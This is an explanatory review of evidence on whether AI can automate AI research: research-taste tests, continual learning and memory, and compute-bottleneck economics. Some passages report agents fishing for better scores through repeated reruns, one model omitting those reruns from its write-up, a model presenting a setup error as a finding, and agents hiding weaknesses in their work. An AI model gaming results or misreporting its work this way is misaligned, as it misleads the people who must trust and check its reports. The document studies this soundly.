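| Resources | 800 agent-hours, about $18,000 | 3,000 chip-hours for each model |
| Human work used for comparison | A week of tuning known methods | A new method good enough to publish |
| Best AI result | 0.97, against 0.23 for people | 15% of the human method's gain |

The different human standards probably explain much of the contrast. Beating a week of tuning is easier than matching an invention that other researchers thought worth publishing. The weak-to-strong agents also worked with very small models, and each training run took less than two hours, so they could learn from many failures.

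Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after correcting for the fact that it made training much slower, and 35% without that correction. The gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5 gained nothing. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. A company that used such agents would have to check every claimed improvement, which would take up the time of the people whose work it wants to automate.

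A shortage of ideas was only part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, two later models that were probably trained on the human paper, didn't match its results either. Fable 5.1 began to build the paper's method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. To persist, it needed to recognise that a good idea can fail at first because of a bug or a poor setting. Doing so takes both engineering skill and research judgment, so better coding alone might close some of the gap.

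### Choosing the next step

Researchers spend much of their day deciding what to do next after a confusing result. Anthropic examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended questions, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed several Claude models the work up to each moment, and asked each model for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

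This judge preferred the suggestion of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had made mistakes, so an AI could score above 50% without having caught up with them. Suppose a researcher makes a good choice nine times in ten, an AI does so six times in ten, and their mistakes are independent. At the moments when the researcher chose badly, the AI would still choose well 60% of the time. But over all moments, the researcher would make the better choice 36% of the time and the AI 6%, and they would do equally well in the rest.

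Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This sample has the opposite bias, because a strong step is hard to improve on. Assuming every step is either a detour or strong, an AI that won 64% of comparisons on detours and 20% on strong steps would win half of all comparisons only if 68% of the researchers' steps were detours, which seems far too many for experienced researchers. A fair comparison would use moments picked at random.

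The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure because both models were tested on the same moments. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the true improvement could be much smaller or larger. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge could only guess where they would have led, but knew that the researcher's choice had led to a detour. This may have made the suggestions look better than they were.

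### Choosing what to study and interpreting the results

TastyBench was an early attempt to test whether AI can recognise research that will matter. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly other papers cited them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 compared the papers' main ideas in pairs, and all three did badly at predicting the ranking. But TastyBench had no human scores for comparison, and it describes citations as a flawed measure. The models are also about a year old and, unlike the judges trained to predict citations or experimental results, had no training for the task.

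Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch AI graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Every submission would have needed revision or been returned immediately if an employee had handed it in.

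The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Even a careful beginner would have suspected the setup first. Such mistakes are especially harmful in AI research because a false finding can determine which experiments a company pays for next.

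Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In the research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks.

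The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. An AI with this bias would tend to stop at its first attempt and judge its own research poorly. If a company used it to grade ideas in training, the training might reinforce its weaknesses.

METR (2026) found similar problems with Claude Mythos 5. In June, METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests before. But on a separate, more open research task, it judged poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks.

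In November, METR had models design new tests of AI, a regular part of AI R&D. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff are experts at designing such tests and may have high standards, but a superhuman AI researcher would have to meet them too.

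Systems that carry out whole research projects have produced some publishable work. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which comes up with ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, so passing shows that AI can produce competent research from start to finish, but not that it chose an important question. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against relying on an AI reviewer alone to judge such papers, and doesn't treat computing power as the main obstacle to better ones.

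In a much larger experiment, described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 35 human laboratories set up 936 agents, chose their topics and left them for twelve weeks to write studies and review one another's work. The agents were good at finding mistakes when they ran the code behind a study, but they had few new ideas. Of the first laboratory's 62 agents, 20 openly corrected mistakes in their own claims before publishing. In InnovationEval, agents with a target to beat had hidden the weaknesses of their work. The corrections here, made by agents whose colleagues could check their claims, are encouraging and suggest that honest reporting depends partly on the setting.

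AI has done better when people chose the question, as in TasteVal, than when it had to find one itself, as in Hall and Myers' test.

### Whether results weaken as the work becomes more open

AI broadly does worse as research tasks become more open. It far exceeds people at speeding up a given piece of code, sometimes beats them at finding methods for a given problem, and usually falls short when it has to decide what to measure or which findings matter. But openness can't be the whole explanation, because the weak-to-strong study and InnovationEval left similar decisions to the AI and had opposite results. How easily an agent can recover from mistakes also matters. It can recover from many bad choices if it gets a reliable score within two hours, but not if it has to wait a week for an ambiguous result.

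The more open tests also tend to have stricter graders. In the training-code test, the AI competes with a person who has at most a day. At Epoch AI and METR, it has to satisfy specialists who know exactly what they want. Part of the apparent decline may therefore come from a higher standard. Wen and colleagues also question whether AI needs taste at all if a varied set of ideas works as well. Their results give this some support, since agents guided by a list of vague directions did much better. A company could easily supply such a list for a small problem, but trying many directions costs far more when each one needs a large training run.

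The weaker areas are improving, though the evidence is thin. When an Epoch AI researcher tried to hand his own tasks to AI in February, it failed all of them. By October, Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and partly automated the work. If the October and November rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained about 17 percentage points in a month, though part of that gain could come from the small number of tasks. OpenAI's best model did not improve. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's own benchmark of self-improvement, and that it post-trained a smaller model from a fairly vague prompt. That took more initiative than following a detailed plan, but OpenAI had still chosen the project.

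Progress has also made the tests less useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR finds these capabilities increasingly hard to measure. In June, METR's tasks were already too easy to put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks.

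There is no series of results for choosing research questions like the one for training code, so nobody can extend a trend to estimate when AI will match the best researchers at this. Tests with a pass mark can also hide progress. If METR's staff reject every evaluation a model designs, the model scores zero, even if its designs are one revision away from being useful.

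## Whether AI must learn on the job to do research

Six months into a project, a researcher knows a great deal that appears in no paper. For example, they may know that a dozen ideas have failed, two of them only because of a bug, that one part of the code overrides a setting without warning, and which colleagues' results usually hold up in larger models. They may also remember a small dip in a curve from last month that still seems worth investigating. Knowledge like this affects almost every choice of what to try next.

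A language model doesn't retain what it learns on the job, because its weights, or parameters, stay fixed between training runs. Within a session it can use anything in its context window, the text it can process at once, so its work often improves as a user corrects it. The next session starts with the same weights and an empty window. Continual learning would let a deployed model make lasting improvements from experience, as an employee does.

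### Why research may need it more than coding

A well-kept software repository contains the code and its past changes, and its tests define success, so an AI that has never seen the project can read the files and check its own work. Research records usually leave out more of what a newcomer needs. They show which experiments people ran, but often not why they dropped an idea or how much they trusted a result. If AI can't acquire that knowledge, companies could automate coding long before they automate research.

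Coding also depends partly on experience. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled engineer with no special knowledge of it. Someone who knows the code well might finish a "one-day" task in an hour. An automated coder has to replace those people too, so AI companies may have to partly solve the problem of learning on the job before they can automate coding.

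Patel made the best-known case that continual learning matters in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. The models were mediocre at first and stayed that way, because he had no way to give them lasting feedback. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next one written instructions. Patel conceded that written summaries work better in software, which consists mostly of text. Even there, Claude Code would often undo an improvement he had worked hard for, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for the change.

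Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work. In December 2025 he predicted that companies would release something called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level learning on the job could take another five to ten years. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) also quotes his argument that companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel, which would be pointless if models could soon learn such things at work.

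Podcast editing with early-2025 models is weak evidence about research today. Kokotajlo shares some of the concern even though he expects fast automation, which is stronger evidence. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he dismisses most supposed limits of current methods but finds continual learning and data efficiency (how much a model learns from each example) "especially plausible". He isn't sure that automating AI R&D requires either, because companies might find substitutes.

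Greenblatt replied to Patel that AI and human learning differ in degree. People notice when something went well or badly and adjust. AI judges its own work less reliably and learns less from each case, but it is improving at both. He guessed that AI would fully automate AI R&D before it matched the best people at learning from few examples.

### Keeping the whole history in context

The simplest substitute is to leave everything in the context window, so that nobody has to decide in advance which details will matter. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested this in six fields, including software engineering and disease forecasting. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure labels. It can learn, for example, that some prices are in cents and others in dollars, but halfway through, the tables change. Asawa and colleagues compared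 each system with a copy that started every question afresh:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it gained 15 of the 60 points it had been missing. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, had a gain of 25.4%. The same model with a notepad had a gain of 18.2%. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, had a gain of 8.6% and cost more than any other system. Agents often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback contradicted them.

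*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the test that most resembles AI research. Five agents worked through series of related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic on several road networks, with 30 minutes for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its session and files throughout, while another started every problem from scratch. The search score below is the best result so far, averaged over the 30 minutes, so finding good solutions early raises it.

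| Agent | Final score without experience | Change in search score from experience | Change in final score from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| Opus 5 | 79.9 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +20.9 | +7.6 |

The experienced copies led by 24 points on average a quarter of the way through, but by only 1.2 at the end. Almost all of the benefit came from reaching a first working solution sooner, or from a better first solution. When Qin and colleagues removed both advantages from the comparison, experience no longer helped any of the agents. So the agents reused code and procedures, much as an engineer who knows the codebase would, but they showed no general improvement in choosing what to try after the first solution. Each series had only three to five problems, which may have been too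 few to teach research judgment.

A larger context window may not prevent errors from building up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested whether agents do worse on long tasks because there is too much text in the window. Limiting the text made performance worse, which suggests that the number of steps is the problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) saw related failures in six-day projects, where agents drifted from their instructions and rarely abandoned approaches that weren't working.

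### Notes and retrieval

When the history outgrows the context window, an agent can write notes and look them up later, but it has to choose what to keep before knowing what it will need. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of managing the history in agents that made 50 or 100 attempts at the same problem, either training a model or speeding up chip code. The baseline dropped the oldest attempts. Keeping one running summary improved results by only 0.3% on average. Keeping a short digest of every attempt, and letting the agent reopen any attempt in full, improved them by 8.6%. This supports Patel's complaint about summaries and suggests a remedy, which is to let the agent go back and find the reason for an earlier decision.

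Deleting lessons that the agent hadn't used in five attempts produced a 4.1% gain. Such deletion is risky on long projects, because a warning about a rare failure may go unused for months before it is needed.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tested ten memory systems over 50 work sessions, in scenarios that included a research assistant keeping track of papers and experiments. One system kept rewriting its notes to fit a fixed length, and with GPT-6 Luna it lost 97% of the facts by the end. A basic search system kept everything, but when a fact had changed, it gave an outdated value more than half the time. When models managed their own notes, the results depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o mini lost 76% of the facts and gave outdated values for half of those that had changed, while GPT-6 Luna lost 9% and gave outdated values for 6%.

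Better note-taking may therefore solve much of the problem of remembering single facts. Questions that depend on a whole series of updates, such as how often a value had changed, were harder, and agents got them wrong even when they could see the full history. Researchers often ask similar questions, such as how many variants of an idea have failed and whether the later ones came closer.

An agent may also ignore a good note. In 55 cases on the hardest tasks of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved notes contained the correct current value, but the agent acted on it in only 30. An agent may also follow a note too closely. In a separate experiment, Qin and colleagues gave agents written lessons from earlier problems, and very specific lessons led Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker type of model. Final results were little better with lessons from related problems than with lessons from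 unrelated ones, and for GPT-5.6 Sol they were worse.

Some systems try to use notes for research judgment. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (2026) describes a system that consults a library of past experiments before deciding whether to test an idea fully. If the library doesn't settle the question, the system runs a small pilot experiment first. *Epi* (2026) presents a system that keeps code, results and research notes across sessions. It has produced 120 record-setting results, made up of 100 improved constructions and 20 numerical bounds. These results show that an agent with notes can sustain a long investigation, at least when new results are easy to compare with old ones.

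### Sharing experience among agents

Agents working in parallel can pool their notes. In *AutoScientists* (2026), five of six agents without shared memory found the same first improvement, and duplicates used about a third of the experiment budget. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared ten agents that shared a forum with ten that worked alone. On one task, the team scored 79.0 on average, while the best of the ten independent agents scored 69.1. Adding a manager made teams worse, because the other agents had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it.

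A shared record that says only "this method failed" can mislead other agents, because the failure may apply only to small models or to one faulty version. The records in *AReaL-RSI* (2026) therefore separate what an agent observed from its explanation, and state the test conditions and remaining doubts. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026), a separate agent writes up each failure from the files, so that the agent that failed can't present it as a near success. The next agent has to accept or reject each record and give a reason. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds that teams benefit from remembering which agent is good at what.

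Shared experience can also make agents too similar. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), agents periodically restart with only the best solution so far and an empty context. This frees them from old assumptions, but they may repeat old failures.

### Putting experience into the weights

A company can also collect records of its agents' work, turn them into training examples and update the model. What the model learns then reaches every copy and takes up no space in the context window. Greenblatt suggests that a model trained on a company's own code might do especially well there. Kokotajlo, replying to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, described a gradual path in which companies add a round of training every week and eventually every day, using more and more data from real work.

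Running many agents can make up for inefficient learning if they encounter the same problem. Suppose a person learns to recognise a type of crash after one case, while a model needs 1,000. If each of 10,000 agents encounters such a crash once every ten weeks, together they collect 1,000 examples a week. But however many agents a company runs, it gets only one example of why a particular team abandoned a particular experiment. A written note seems a better way to keep that information than training the model on it.

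A more radical approach is to let a model change its weights while in use. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and its marked answers to mathematics problems. It could write new values and test them, but not run ordinary training. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions. Smaller models in the same family did worse. One made no edit, and two damaged themselves.

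The successful edit seems to have fixed a fault more than it added knowledge. The original model often got stuck, once repeating a sentence 549 times until it ran out of space, and the edited model got stuck less often. Each session also started from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could build up months of experience this way.

### Who plans in coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, offers indirect evidence of what people still contribute. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Each prompt from a novice at the task led to about five actions by Claude, compared with 12 for an expert. Sessions with novices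 ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users at the intermediate level or above.

Habit and the design of the tool probably explain part of the planning figure. People who open a coding session usually have a goal already, and the study excluded automated use with no person involved. It also didn't test whether Claude would have planned worse if people had let it make more of the decisions.

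The results on expertise suggest that context matters too. Anthropic's definition of an expert includes an accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which rules a script must enforce, information Claude couldn't get from the code. Most of the improvement in success came between novice and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the task provided most of the benefit. But experts also recovered better when something went wrong, which takes judgment as well as information. Missing context can't be the whole explanation either, because a newer model did better than an older one with the same context in Anthropic's test of next-step choices.

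The raw difference between novices and experts, 140% more actions per prompt, overstates the effect of expertise. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation and other differences, each step up its five-point expertise scale came with about 9% more actions per prompt, or about 41% more from novice to expert. A model also rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make the user look less expert. Few of these sessions were AI research, where the missing context may be harder to put into a prompt.

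### Whether new models and many copies are enough

One reply to Patel is that AI companies don't need any single agent to learn as an employee does. Each new model can learn general lessons from the last one's work, and thousands of copies can finish a project before long-term memory matters. If agents do six months of human work in a week, they need to remember only that week. In Qin and colleagues' tests, the two models that did best without experience got no better final results with it, which fits this view. But those problems took half an hour, and agents can't shorten a project this way if its experiments take weeks to run.

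Frequent model changes can also erase what a system has learned. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model partway through some of their tests. In the system that kept rewriting its notes, switching from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the newer Haiku 5.5 raised the share of stored facts lost by 64 percentage points. Systems that stored the original records lost almost nothing. A company that expects to replace its models every few months therefore has good reason to keep the original records, even if its current model summarizes them very well.

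If these substitutes fall short, AI companies will need real continual learning, which automated coding should bring sooner. Kokotajlo expects an advance that would otherwise come in 2032 could come within months of a superhuman coder's arrival. It might take longer, because checking whether a model keeps improving over months of work is slow unless researchers can simulate those months.

Running more copies of an AI agent helps least with learning from the largest training runs, because these happen too rarely to give the copies much experience to pool. Every agent could still read the records of those runs, and would miss only what people learned from them but didn't or couldn't write down.

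## How far computing power for experiments limits the gain

Experiments need chips even if AI does the coding. One of the AI researchers Forethought interviewed in 2024 expected no enormous speedup even from abundant AI labour, because experiments were already backlogged for lack of compute. At a company with such a backlog, faster coding would mostly add to the experiments waiting to run. But a company can also use extra labour to design better experiments or reduce the compute each one needs, so the gain depends on how far labour can substitute for chips. AI forecasters have borrowed economists' standard formulas for this kind of question.

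### Two formulas for research output

Let *L* be the labour that goes into research, whether from people or AI, and *C* the experiment compute. Both equal 1 before AI helps, so *L* = 4 means that staff work four times as fast. The simpler formula, called Cobb–Douglas, is

research progress = *L*^*a* × *C*^(1−*a*)

Research progress here means the pace at which methods improve, relative to the pace before AI helped. The weight of labour is *a*, a number between 0 and 1. If *a* is 0.55, 1% more labour speeds up research by about 0.55%, and 1% more compute by about 0.45%. Doubling both doubles the pace, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by about 1.46, however much labour the company already has.

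The constant-elasticity formula is more flexible:

research progress = (α*L*^ρ + (1 − α)*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight of labour, and ρ sets how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches Cobb–Douglas. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute caps the pace. At σ = 0, extra labour is useless without extra compute.

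### What a fourfold labour uplift would bring

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had made its staff about four times more productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimated how much this would speed up AI progress, using the Cobb–Douglas formula with *a* = 0.55. With fixed compute, research would go about 2.15 times faster (4^0.55). Greenblatt attributed two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which wouldn't speed up, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times faster.

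Greenblatt considers weights from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, a fourfold labour uplift makes research 1.5 to 2.6 times faster. On Greenblatt's assumptions, doubling overall progress requires research to be 2.5 times faster, and the labour uplift needed for that depends even more on the weight. It is 5.3 times at a weight of 0.55, 3.7 at 0.7 and 21 at 0.3. Greenblatt understands that the required uplift is about eight times in the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic's statement implied about 40, which would correspond to a weight of only 0.25, and Greenblatt was very sceptical of it.

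In the formula, an uplift of *L* = 4 means that every employee does everything four times faster, including reading, meetings and thinking. That is worth much more than having four times as many employees, who would have to coordinate and would sometimes duplicate one another's work. It is also different from producing four times as much code. Greenblatt's guess for this uplift in April was only 1.55. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, based on an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic merged each day.

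If coding takes up 60% of a researcher's time, Amdahl's law limits the labour uplift from instant automated coding to a factor of 2.5. The earlier formula then gives a rough estimate that research would go 1.66 times faster and overall progress 1.44 times faster, unless the company changed how it worked.

### When labour and chips are complements

Suppose instead that labour and compute have equal weight and σ is 0.5, so that ρ is −1. A fourfold labour uplift then gives

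research progress = 1 / (0.5/4 + 0.5/1) = 1.6

As labour grows without limit, the term 0.5/4 shrinks toward zero and the pace approaches 1/0.5, or 2, so no number of AI programmers, however capable, could make research more than twice as fast. The table shows the pace for several elasticities, with equal weights and fixed compute.

| Labour uplift | σ = 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.5 |
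|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

The elasticity changes the estimated gain by a factor of five at a hundredfold uplift but hardly at all at a fourfold uplift, so it is difficult to measure from what AI has done so far.

Epoch AI has used evidence from other industries to argue for a low ceiling. One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, and Epoch AI concluded that a similar value in AI research would stop runaway progress before software became ten times more efficient. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs the argument and derives a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Estimates from across the economy imply ceilings from 2 to about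 100 times today's pace.

Forethought gives several reasons to distrust the comparison. In the industrial data, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies about twofold, while automation could multiply research labour by thousands. The data also cover adding workers, but not making them think better or faster. And AI companies can often test an idea on a small model, while a washing-machine factory can't save on equipment by making smaller washing machines. Forethought finds any ceiling below ten implausible and thinks σ probably lies between 0.83 and 1.

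That conclusion rests mainly on intuition about what very capable researchers could do with today's chips, and the people best placed to judge disagree with one another. The five researchers in Forethought's interviews thought 900 times as much labour would speed up progress between 2 and 20 times. With equal weights, the formula gives a speed-up of about 2 times for an elasticity of 0.5, about 10 for 0.83 and 30 for Cobb–Douglas, so their answers cover most of the table.

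### Working backwards from a doubling of progress

In November 2026, Cotra worked backwards from METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. If better algorithms account for two thirds of normal progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total, or three times as fast if they account for half. Since AI may not have caused all of the acceleration, Cotra uses a range of two to three for the research speedup due to AI. She gives labour and compute equal weight, so the labour uplift must be the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times.

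That uplift is enough only at the start, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each later improvement takes more work. Hiring and chip purchases grew fast enough to offset this at the old pace of progress, but they aren't growing fast enough to offset it at double that pace. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising to hold progress at double speed, and Cotra guesses that it would need to be about 10 after several months. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

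The agreement between those two numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the starting range depends heavily on the weight given to labour. The range would be 3.5 to 7.4 with Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, and 10 to 39 with a weight of 0.3. If labour and computing power are strong complements, the calculation may have no answer. For example, at an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited labour could double the pace of research but never triple it.

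So if AI did double Anthropic's progress, either labour and compute replace each other fairly well or the company also gave its researchers more compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for the second explanation, since a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Compute for experiments, however, is a separate quantity. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis.

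### What company data suggest about the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity for AI research. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They estimated the elasticity from how compute per employee changed with relative prices. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace labour with compute will buy much more compute per employee. When the ratio of wages to compute prices doubles, compute per employee should rise by a factor of 2^σ, where σ is the elasticity.

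Measured this way, σ was 2.58, so a doubling of wages relative to the price of compute was associated with a sixfold rise in compute per employee. By this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version of the model in which researchers need experiments of a certain size rather than raw compute. They assumed that this size grows in step with the company's largest training runs, and they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

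Both results come from the same spending records. Suppose that over some years an arithmetic operation becomes four times cheaper while the largest training runs become a hundred times bigger. An experiment at a fixed fraction of the largest run then costs 25 times as much. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute and a shrinking share on wages. If the input they were buying is compute, they shifted towards it as it got cheaper, as one would expect with substitutes. But if the input is large experiments, they spent a growing share on something whose price was rising faster than wages, which suggests that staff couldn't do without it.

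The data can't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for experiment compute over time, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the estimate based on large experiments badly wrong. The estimate based on raw compute is also fragile. When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make labour and compute weak complements. Companies may also have bought chips for reasons that the method ignores, such as preparing for future products.

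Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute "mixed". They think how much compute limits the gain depends on whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the largest training runs do. Forethought argues that they don't. Over ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-full-size experiments that anyone could run fell sharply, but progress in algorithms didn't slow.

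This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero if experiments were already the scarce input. But skilled labour may have been scarcer for much of that decade. If so, companies could lose some of their large experiments without much harm. Automated coding would end the labour shortage, and a shortage of experiments could then limit progress for the first time.

A few years of figures from several companies on how they divide their research spending could replace the assumption that most weakens Whitfill and Wu's estimates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls for companies to publish how they split this spending among staff, data, experiment compute and running AI agents. Anthropic has begun to report how it allocates compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

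### Ways around the shortage

People who expect fast progress despite limited chips usually point first to smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicted the full-size result, a company could run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test takes. Companies already test at small scale, so any gain depends on whether AI lets them go smaller still. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and think more research could plausibly improve this. If a company could learn as much from runs a tenth of today's size, Greenblatt's formula would give a speedup of 2.8.

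Small tests can also miss benefits that appear in large models. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that reduces the memory a model needs to relate words to one another. Researchers first tried it mainly on small models, where memory wasn't a problem and the benefits weren't obvious. It later became important in large models such as PaLM and Falcon. But someone could have predicted the benefit by calculating how memory use grows with model size, so careful thought can replace at least some large experiments.

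Coding directly relieves the shortage of computing power only by making code more efficient. If agents made every experiment run twice as fast, the company could run twice as many on the same chips, and research would go 1.37 times faster by Greenblatt's formula. AI is very good at speeding up code in tests, but gains on code that a company has already tuned are likely to be much smaller. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, cut the training time of a large language model by 1%. Today's agents are far better, but the amount of waste they can remove is limited, and each chip has a maximum number of operations per second.

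Efficiency gains also reduce the computing power needed for the largest training runs. If the company responds by training larger models, and useful experiments have to grow to match, it can run no more experiments than before. If it only needs to reach a fixed level of ability, such as that of a superhuman AI researcher, it can use the computing power it saves for extra experiments.

Some research, such as improving prompts or the software around a model, needs little compute. Forethought argues that a compute shortage would stop progress only if it blocked every route to better AI, since a company can switch to whichever route makes the best use of its labour. That is a fair criticism of applying one elasticity to all research. But the easy improvements on low-compute routes will eventually run out, and those routes may not supply the skills that an automated coder lacks.

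Companies with few chips offer a partial test of how much compute limits research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and says that having less compute makes it harder to run experiments. With equal labour and a tenth of the compute, a company would do research at 35% of the richer company's pace by Greenblatt's formula, and at 18% if the elasticity is 0.5. Yet DeepSeek soon caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its success is only weak evidence, because a follower can skip many of the experiments that the leader had to run.

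Finally, a company can shift chips from training to experiments. At the 2024 ratio reported for OpenAI, moving a third of training compute would double experiment compute and make research 1.37 times as fast. The next model's training run would then have to be smaller or finish later. Running the AI workers also takes chips, but an automated coder that used 5% of experiment compute would slow research by only about 2%.

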